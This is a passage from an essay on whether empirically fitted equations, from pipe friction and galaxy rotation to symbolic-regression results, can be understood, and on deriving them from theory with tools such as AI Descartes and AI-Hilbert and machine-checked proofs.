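$$C_f\,Re^{1/4} = G\left(Re^{3/4}\,\frac{\varepsilon}{d} + Re^{1/2}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{d} + 0.019\right)\right)$$

The correction cut the mean relative error from 3.55% to 2.88%, with the clearest improvement between the two limiting cases. An engineer can use the formula with a plot of $G$ and see how it relates to the older laws. But the correction has no derivation, and Xia and Zhang do not explain what the 0.019 stands for.

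They say that the correction leaves both limits intact because Goldenfeld's term dominates when $Re$ is large. Anyone can check how large $Re$ has to be. In Nikuradse's roughest pipe, $\varepsilon/d$ was about 1/30, so at a Reynolds number of a million, Goldenfeld's term is 1,054 and the correction is 52. In his least rough pipe, $\varepsilon/d$ was about 1/1,000, and at the same Reynolds number the terms are 32 and 20. In that pipe, the Reynolds number would have to exceed a billion before the correction fell below a tenth of Goldenfeld's term.

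For a perfectly smooth pipe, the input to $G$ is $0.019\sqrt{Re}$, which grows with $Re$, so the new formula agrees with the Blasius law only while $G$ stays constant. Real smooth pipes also depart from the Blasius law at high Reynolds numbers, so the correction may reflect a real physical effect, or it may just be a convenient way to adjust the curve's shape.

### Gravity in galaxies

The stars and gas in the outer parts of galaxies orbit faster than the gravity of the visible matter can explain. Astronomers compare two accelerations at each distance from a galaxy's centre. One, $g_{\rm bar}$, is what the visible stars and gas should produce by Newton's law. The other, $g_{\rm obs}$, is what the measured rotation implies. A single curve, the *radial acceleration relation*, connects them closely in many galaxies:

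$$g_{\rm obs} = \frac{g_{\rm bar}}{1 - e^{-\sqrt{g_{\rm bar}/g_0}}}$$

The fitted constant $g_0$ is about $10^{-10}$ metres per second squared, roughly a hundred-billionth of gravity at the Earth's surface. *Cusps, cores, and one acceleration* (2026) refitted the relation to 2,803 measurements from 175 galaxies. The measurements typically differ from the curve by a factor of 1.4, about as much as measurement error would produce.

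An astronomer can learn a good deal from this formula. Where gravity is strong, the exponential vanishes and the two accelerations are equal, as in Newton's theory. Where it is weak, $g_{\rm obs}$ approaches $\sqrt{g_{\rm bar}\,g_0}$. Far from a galaxy of visible mass $M$, $g_{\rm bar}$ is $GM/r^2$, and a circular orbit at speed $v$ requires an acceleration of $v^2/r$. Setting $v^2/r$ equal to $\sqrt{GMg_0}/r$ gives

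$$v^4 = GMg_0.$$

The equation no longer contains distance, so the rotation speed should stay the same however far out it is measured, and a galaxy that rotates twice as fast should have 16 times the visible mass. *On the physical origin of the radial acceleration relation* (2026) notes that the most massive spiral galaxies depart considerably from this rule.

Astronomers disagree about why the relation holds. Most attribute the extra acceleration to dark matter, in which case the relation must somehow result from the way galaxies form. In a rival theory, Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND), the laws of motion or gravity change at very low accelerations. MOND assumes the strong and weak limits but does not determine the curve between them. *On the physical origin of the radial acceleration relation* offers its own derivation, with a different formula, and describes the question as intensely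 debated.

Recent observations also raise doubts about whether one curve fits all galaxies. *The radial acceleration relation at the EDGE of galaxy formation* (2025) says that neither standard cosmology nor modified gravity fully explains the known deviations. *Physical Law Ecology* (2026) lists several, including galaxies at the centres of clusters that do not follow the standard curve. *Is the acceleration scale of the radial acceleration relation tracking the cosmic expansion rate?* (2026) discusses measurements in which $g_0$ was larger in the distant past. If those measurements are right, $g_0$ is not a constant of nature, which could not have been learned from the formula alone.

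### Why a good fit does not single out an equation

Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira (2023), in *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation*, asked whether the usual formula describes the data better than others do. They generated every formula with up to nine nodes from a fixed set of building blocks, about 22 million, and fitted each to 2,696 measurements from 147 galaxies. They ranked the formulas, shortest first, by *description length*, the amount of information needed to write down a formula, its constants and the errors it leaves. A longer formula therefore ranks above a shorter one only if it fits well enough to offset its extra length.

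At least 17 formulas beat the usual one. In units of $10^{-10}$ metres per second squared, the winner was

$$g_{\rm obs} = 0.84\left(|g_{\rm bar} - 0.02|^{0.38} + g_{\rm bar}\right).$$

Desmond and colleagues score this formula as about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the usual one. But an astronomer would be unlikely to take it for a law of nature, because the predicted acceleration falls from 0.15 to 0.02 as $g_{\rm bar}$ rises from 0.01 to 0.02, then returns to 0.17 at 0.03. They attribute this dip to the limit of nine nodes, since a sharp kink is the simplest way to bend a short formula.

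They also tested the search on artificial measurements, generated from the usual formula with the same range and errors as the real ones. Fifteen formulas still scored better than the one used to generate the data, and the best was $0.009 + 0.63\,g_{\rm bar} + \sqrt{g_{\rm bar}}$. The table compares the two.

| $g_{\rm bar}$ | True formula | Winning formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (outside the data) | 0.011 | 0.019 |
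| 0.01 | 0.111 | 0.115 |
| 0.1 | 0.388 | 0.388 |
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 (outside the data) | 1,000 | 662 |

The formulas differ by much less than the scatter in the data where most of the measurements lie, but they imply different physics outside the data. The true formula turns into Newton's law at high accelerations, while the top-ranked formula makes gravity there a third weaker than Newton's law does. Desmond and colleagues say that adding measurements of the same kind would not be enough to put the true formula at the top, and that astronomers would need smaller errors or, preferably, a wider range of accelerations. They conclude that these data can neither establish MOND nor rule it out. *Comparison of MOND and Verlinde's emergent gravity in dwarf spheroidals* (2026) agrees that infinitely many curves satisfy MOND's two limits and that observations are too uncertain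 to pick one.

The same thing happens when a good theory is available. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, ran the search on measurements of the universe's expansion rate at different times. Cosmologists derive an equation for this rate from general relativity, yet 38 formulas ranked above it on one dataset and 36 on another. Desmond does not conclude that the accepted equation is wrong. The winning formulas are simpler and behave almost identically over the limited period the data cover. Cosmologists have reasons beyond these data to keep the accepted equation.

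People's expectations can also determine which formula ranks first. Desmond searched for the energy function behind inflation, a burst of rapid expansion in the very early universe. There are effectively only three measured numbers to fit. The top-ranked formula was $\exp(-\exp(\exp(\exp\phi)))$, where $\phi$ is the strength of the field that drove inflation. He doubts that any sensible theory of particle physics would produce this. When he changed the scoring to favour formulas resembling ones physicists had already proposed, more conventional formulas ranked first.

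PySR and similar search programs sample possible formulas and can miss good ones. Desmond describes a test with 100,000 noise-free points from a bell curve. His exhaustive search identified the curve with a seven-node formula, but only one of the five other programs found it, and in a needlessly long form. So a scientist who sees one good formula on a trade-off curve cannot assume that no other is equally good.

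### Balmer's formula

An unexplained equation can nevertheless be right. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for the wavelengths of the visible light that hydrogen emits:

$$\lambda = 364.56\ \text{nm} \times \frac{m^2}{m^2 - 4}, \qquad m = 3, 4, 5, 6$$

| $m$ | Formula (nm) | Measured at the time (nm) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 656.21 | 656.21 |
| 4 | 486.08 | 486.07 |
| 5 | 434.00 | 434.01 |
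| 6 | 410.13 | 410.12 |

Balmer did not know why hydrogen follows this rule, but physicists could use it. Setting $m = 7$ gives 397.0 nanometres, which matches a line astronomers had seen in starlight. Replacing the 4, which is $2^2$, with $1^2$ or $3^2$ and adjusting the constant to match gives more series of lines, which physicists later found in the ultraviolet and infrared.

Niels Bohr derived the formula in 1913, 28 years after Balmer published it. In Bohr's model, an electron can have only certain energies, and it emits light when it drops from one to another. He calculated Balmer's constant from the electron's mass and charge, the speed of light and Planck's constant. He could also work out what else the formula applied to. A helium atom that has lost one of its two electrons should follow the same rule with wavelengths about a quarter as long, and Bohr used this to reassign to helium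 some lines that others had attributed to hydrogen. Newton's derivation of Kepler's third law had similarly explained why the law's constant is different for Jupiter's moons than for the planets.

Balmer's formula had an advantage over the four recent equations even before Bohr explained it. It matched four measurements to within about one part in 40,000 with a single fitted constant, and very few short formulas could do that. The galaxy data scatter by a factor of 1.4, which means many formulas could fit them. Desmond's own example is Planck's law for the light from hot objects, an empirical formula that quantum mechanics later explained.

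### Prediction, checking and design without a theory

The four equations remove the opacity that comes from size. Other researchers had predicted perovskites accurately with large collections of decision trees, but nobody could hold those models in mind. With $\tau$, a chemist can work out on paper why NaBeCl$_3$ fails and which ion to replace. The formula is used without a network, so there is no hidden opacity. Most of the four do well on de Regt's test of intelligibility, applied here to single equations, because specialists can see many of their consequences without exact calculation.

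An equation that no theory explains can still be useful in practice. Bartel and colleagues used their formula to list compounds to make, and Grundner and colleagues found and corrected an unphysical response to humidity in theirs. For both tasks, it was enough to know how the output depends on the inputs.

Knowing where an equation will fail is harder. Some warning signs are visible in the formulas, such as the stratocumulus term that turns negative. But researchers could not have told from the formulas that the cloud equation's constants for water and ice would grow sixfold on other data, or that $g_0$ in the galaxy formula might change over time. They learned both from new data. Researchers also had to test the dark-matter formula on dense halos they had held back to find out that it did well there.

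Even a partial link to theory can make an equation easier to trust. Engineers have more reason to trust the pipe formula near the Blasius and Strickler laws than between them, because they have independent evidence for those limits. Grundner and colleagues required their cloud equation to meet physical conditions, such as never predicting less cloud when humidity rises. These conditions rule out many formulas that fit the data equally well, although they do not explain the one that remains.

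Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, doubt that finding equations is what astronomers need most. They write that papers in which AI rediscovers Newton's laws have had "little impact on actual astronomical research". In their view, such papers rest on an outdated picture of astronomy, in which the goal is to derive fundamental equations. Modern astronomers make most of their discoveries by observing things that do not fit existing theories, so better instruments usually matter more than better formulas. They add that astronomers already know the basic forces at work in galaxies and can simulate them well, but want to understand how those forces produced the galaxies we see.

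The objection is fair for rediscoveries, which by definition add nothing to what astronomers know about nature. It applies less to the cloud equation, which has improved a working climate model, or to the radial acceleration relation, which is central to an ongoing dispute about dark matter. However, astronomers found that relation by measuring galaxies. The exhaustive search made a more modest but still useful contribution. It showed that the right formula cannot be determined from the existing measurements, and it identified the kind of new observations that could determine it.

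## Whether a fitted equation can be derived from theory afterwards

Balmer's formula had no derivation for 28 years. Several research groups now try to shorten such delays by giving the search program some theory along with the data. They use the theory either as rules that the equation must obey or as axioms from which it must follow.

### Rules that an equation must obey

The simplest rule is that the units must match. Suppose a program is looking for the time $p$ that two bodies at distance $d$ take to orbit each other, and that it may use their masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the gravitational constant $G$. Apart from a numerical factor, every equation with consistent units then has the form

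$$p^2 = \frac{d^3}{G M},$$

where $M$ is some combination of the two masses. Units alone cannot determine which combination. Symmetry helps, because swapping the two bodies should not change the period, so $M$ cannot be $m_1$ alone. A known limit helps too. A planet of negligible mass still has a definite period, which excludes $M=\sqrt{m_1m_2}$. But $M=\sqrt{m_1^2+m_2^2}$ passes all three tests, and the right answer is $m_1+m_2$. For two stars of equal mass, the wrong formula makes the period 19% too long.

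*Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses more specific rules from each field. A language model suggests rules, experts compare them with the data and discard the bad ones, and the language model then writes a program that checks whether each candidate equation satisfies the rest. Under the rules for *E. coli*, nothing grows if there are no bacteria, growth stops at lethal temperatures and acidities, and growth has a single peak as either one varies. The search tolerates violations at first and penalises them more heavily as it goes on.

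They tested this on simulated growth data, using an error measure on which always predicting the average scores 1. Under conditions outside the training data, their equation had an error of 0.0016, compared with 0.71 for PySR's. When they discarded every rule-breaking candidate from the start, the error barely changed under familiar conditions but rose to 0.30 under unfamiliar ones. The equations kept by this stricter version also obeyed the rules, so obeying them was evidently not enough to make an equation extrapolate well. When they supplied false rules that put the best growth at 15 °C and pH 4, the results were about as good as with no rules.

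In one of their tests, the program recovered the law of a simulated oscillator almost exactly. In another, about a chemical whose concentration $A$ changes over time, the true law was

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -0.19A^2 + \frac{0.46A^2}{0.75A^4+1},$$

and the program returned

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{\,0.92/\left((A^A)^A-0.14\right)^{(A^{-0.86}+0.14)^{A+0.01}}}\left(0.458-0.142\,e^A\right).$$

A chemist can still find the equilibrium from the last bracket, which is correctly zero when $A$ is about 1.17, but the rest of the equation is unreadable. The equation is also wrong far from equilibrium. At $A=3$, the true rate is −1.64, but the formula with unrounded constants gives −3.02. It does have the right equilibrium and a steady approach to it, the two properties Xiao and colleagues had required.

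### Measuring the distance to a theory

A derivation can settle what the rules leave open. Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2021) combine symbolic regression with a theorem prover, a program that tests whether a statement follows from given axioms, in *AI Descartes*. For two orbiting bodies, their axioms are:

1. The bodies circle their common centre of mass, at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ from it, so $m_1d_1 = m_2d_2$.
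2. The distance between them is $d = d_1 + d_2$.
3. Gravity pulls them together with the force $F_g = Gm_1m_2/d^2$.
4. Keeping the second body on its circle takes the force $F_c = m_2d_2w^2$, where $w$ is its angular speed.
5. These forces are equal.
6. The period is $p = 2\pi/w$.

A further axiom says that the masses, the distances and the period are positive. The first two axioms give $d_2 = m_1d/(m_1+m_2)$. Putting this into the fourth and setting the forces equal gives $w^2 = G(m_1+m_2)/d^3$, and the sixth then gives Kepler's third law,

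$$p^2 = \frac{4\pi^2d^3}{G(m_1+m_2)}.$$

The search program had only measurements of masses, distances and periods. For pairs of stars, it proposed three formulas, in units that make the constant equal to 1:

| Candidate for $p$ | Largest error on the data | Largest distance from the theory at the same points |
|---|---|---|
| A long expression with terms such as $m_1^3m_2^2$ | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| $\left(\sqrt{d^3}+m_1^3m_2/\sqrt d\right)/\sqrt{m_1+m_2}$ | 0.31% | 0.31% |
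| $\sqrt{d^3/(0.9967\,m_1+m_2)}$ | 0.53% | 0.08% |

None of these formulas follows from the axioms; even the last would need a 1 in place of 0.9967. A pass-or-fail test would have rejected all three. Cornelio and colleagues instead measure how far each formula's predictions are from those the axioms imply, which reverses the ranking by fit. The formula that fits the data worst is closest to the theory, presumably because the others also fit measurement errors. Its predictions are never more than 0.2% from the theory's over the whole range of masses and distances in the data. The prover ran out of time computing this bound for the other two.

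The method can also expose a missing variable. For the solar system, the search returned $p=\sqrt{0.1319\,d^3}$, which contains no masses because the Sun's mass is constant and the planets' masses have little effect. The formula was within about 0.5% of the theory for the planets, but the difference grew when the researchers extended the range of masses tenfold.

Theory and data do not always favour the same equation. Irving Langmuir's theory of how gas sticks to a surface assumes $S_0$ sites that hold one molecule each. Molecules land at a rate proportional to the pressure $P$ and the number of free sites, and leave at a rate proportional to the number of occupied ones. At equilibrium the two rates are equal, so the amount of gas on the surface is

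$$q = \frac{S_0KP}{1+KP},$$

where $K$ is the ratio of the two rate constants. For methane on mica, the search found $P/(0.00927P+0.0759)$. The prover showed that this has Langmuir's form, which gives the fitted numbers a meaning: $S_0$ is about 108 and $K$ about 0.12. But its largest error was 12.6%, and another candidate, $(P^2+2P-1)/(0.00888P^2+0.118P)$, had one of only 4.9%. That candidate gives a negative amount of gas at pressures below 0.41, so a chemist would reject it. Still, its better fit at other pressures could mean that Langmuir's simple theory leaves something out, and no derivation from that theory would reveal it.

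### When the axioms are wrong or incomplete

AI-Descartes assumes that its axioms are correct and complete. Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues (2023) relax this assumption in *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert*. AI-Hilbert searches for an equation and its derivation together. It writes each axiom as a polynomial that equals zero, multiplies it by another polynomial, and adds up the results. The sum must also equal zero, and this equation is a law that follows from the axioms.

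Srivastava, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI Noether*, give a small example with the axioms $x^2-ay^2=0$ and $by-z=0$. Multiplying the first by $b^2$ and the second by $a(by+z)$ gives

$$b^2(x^2-ay^2) + a(by+z)(by-z) = b^2x^2-az^2,$$

so $b^2x^2=az^2$. The two multipliers are the proof, and anyone can check it by multiplying out. The variable $y$ has disappeared, as the forces do in the derivation of Kepler's law.

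Cory-Wright and colleagues gave AI-Hilbert five correct axioms for orbits and one false one, a formula fitted to planets around other stars that ignores the mass of the lighter body. For two stars of equal mass, that formula makes the period 41% too long. The program could use at most five of the six axioms and was given four observations of real pairs of stars. It left out the false axiom and derived Kepler's law from the other five. In a similar test about moving clocks, the program used data to choose an axiom from relativity over a Newtonian one. In both tests, however, people had already written down the correct axioms, and the program only had to pick them out.

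Another test replaced some or all of the axioms with generated, noise-free data. Without the axiom about the centre of mass, the program needed 46 data points to find Kepler's law, and with no axioms it needed 71. With fewer points, it returned equations that fitted the data almost perfectly but were wrong. More data can thus make up for a missing axiom in the search for the right equation, but the equation then can't be fully derived from the axioms that remain.

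*AI Noether* describes a program that takes an equation that cannot be derived from a theory's axioms and looks for a further axiom that would make the derivation possible. Given Kepler's third law and every orbital axiom except the law of gravity, it found the law of gravity. It recovered each of the five axioms when only that one was missing, but succeeded in only five of ten cases with two or three missing. It failed, for example, when both force laws were missing.

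This resembles Newton's step from Kepler's law to gravitation, but the program had a large head start because its remaining axioms already included a variable for the gravitational force and the assumption that this force keeps the bodies in orbit. Kepler had no such concept. Different theories can also imply the same equation. In the small example, someone who knows that $b^2x^2=az^2$ and $x^2=ay^2$ could complete the theory with $by=z$, $by=-z$ or $a=0$. Srivastava and colleagues note that some of these options will make no physical sense, and recognising them takes knowledge that is not in the equations.

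None of these programs can explain an equation whose theory does not yet exist. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), data limit which equations are plausible, and background theory limits which are meaningful. Without a theory, only the first limit applies. AI-Hilbert and AI Noether also need axioms and laws in polynomial form, which excludes the logarithm in the perovskite formula and the exponential in the galaxy relation. The tests used laws that scientists had already explained, so the researchers knew which axioms to supply.

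### A proof that nobody can follow

The derivation of Kepler's law takes a few lines, but other derivations may be longer. AI-Hilbert also proved a Bell inequality, a limit on how strongly measurements can be correlated if a single probability distribution describes all their possible results. The proof is a sum of more than forty probabilities, each multiplied by a positive number. Probabilities are never negative, so the sum cannot be negative, and the limit follows. A reader can check this without understanding why the limit is 4.

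Much longer machine proofs now exist. In 2026 an AI system from OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, with a smooth external force, can develop a singularity (a point where the solution breaks down) in finite time. As *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) explains, OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step against the axioms. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examines ten other OpenAI results, also with Lean proofs, in fields from geometry to quantum information. An AI system might one day derive the perovskite formula from quantum mechanics in a proof that a computer can check but no chemist can follow. Chemists could then read the equation, but its link to theory would be opaque to them.

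*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) defends knowledge gained in this way. It starts from the Four Color Theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 cases, which a computer took more than a month to check. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that people know the theorem only as they know an experimental result, because they have to assume the computer is reliable.

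Duede and Davey side with the philosopher Tyler Burge, who compared the computer to memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma this morning may use it without testing her memory, and her conclusion still rests on the proof. Appel and Haken's program did what they would have done themselves, only faster, and they knew at each point what it was doing. Their conclusion therefore rests on the reasoning the program carried out, unless they have reason to suspect a fault.

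If a neural network trained to recognise four-colourable maps judged the 1,834 cases, its verdict would only be good evidence, even if it had never made a mistake, because nobody would know what procedure it followed. But suppose an opaque AI system writes out a full proof, and a checking program goes through it one inference at a time, as a person would. Duede and Davey argue that people then know the theorem by reason alone, because the checker is transparent, even though the system is opaque and the proof may be too long for anyone to read.

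There is a strong case for accepting machine derivations of fitted equations, partly because checkers catch errors that readers miss. In Cory-Wright and colleagues' printed proof of Kepler's law, the multiplier for the axiom that equates the two forces has the wrong sign, so the forces do not cancel. Few readers would multiply out five polynomials to find this error, but a program can do it instantly. A checked derivation would also show chemists under which assumptions the formula holds, which fitting cannot do.

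The opposing case is that people used to learn why a result was true by checking it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) describes understanding as a by-product of that work, and points out that a person may be unable to follow a proof that a checker can. For example, the AI system AlphaGeometry solved an Olympiad problem in more than a hundred steps, many of which its developers called "extremely tedious to a human reader". *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) expects proofs that are "not merely unread but unreadable", which would leave mathematicians knowing that important statements are true without knowing why. It also cites a stricter test from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asks for proofs whose methods are surprising at first but seem natural with hindsight.

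Some of the difficulty may come from style. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared the earlier results cited in AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements*. AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled human ones, and this held across models. Mathematicians could learn to read a consistent style, but that would not shorten a proof with a million steps.

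A checker also cannot verify that the formal statement means what people think it means. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) warns about errors in translating an informal statement into a formal one, and Kallel (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, argues that easy checking leaves more of this work to a limited number of qualified readers. In science, the axioms must also be true of the world. A checker would have accepted a valid derivation from the false axiom about orbits, and rejecting that axiom took observations of real stars. Duede and Davey leave open how far checkers could provide knowledge outside mathematics.

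Scientists can get much of what a derivation offers from the statement it proves, even if they cannot read the proof. For example, anyone can see the role of the central body's mass in Newton's version of Kepler's third law. If the proof is machine-checked, researchers could also see which axioms it uses, then remove one and check whether a proof still exists. But they would lose the intermediate steps, which show how the assumptions combine to produce the result and often suggest what else those assumptions might explain. Chemists with an unreadable proof of the perovskite formula would know that the formula follows from quantum mechanics, but most of the difficulty of understanding why would now lie in the proof.
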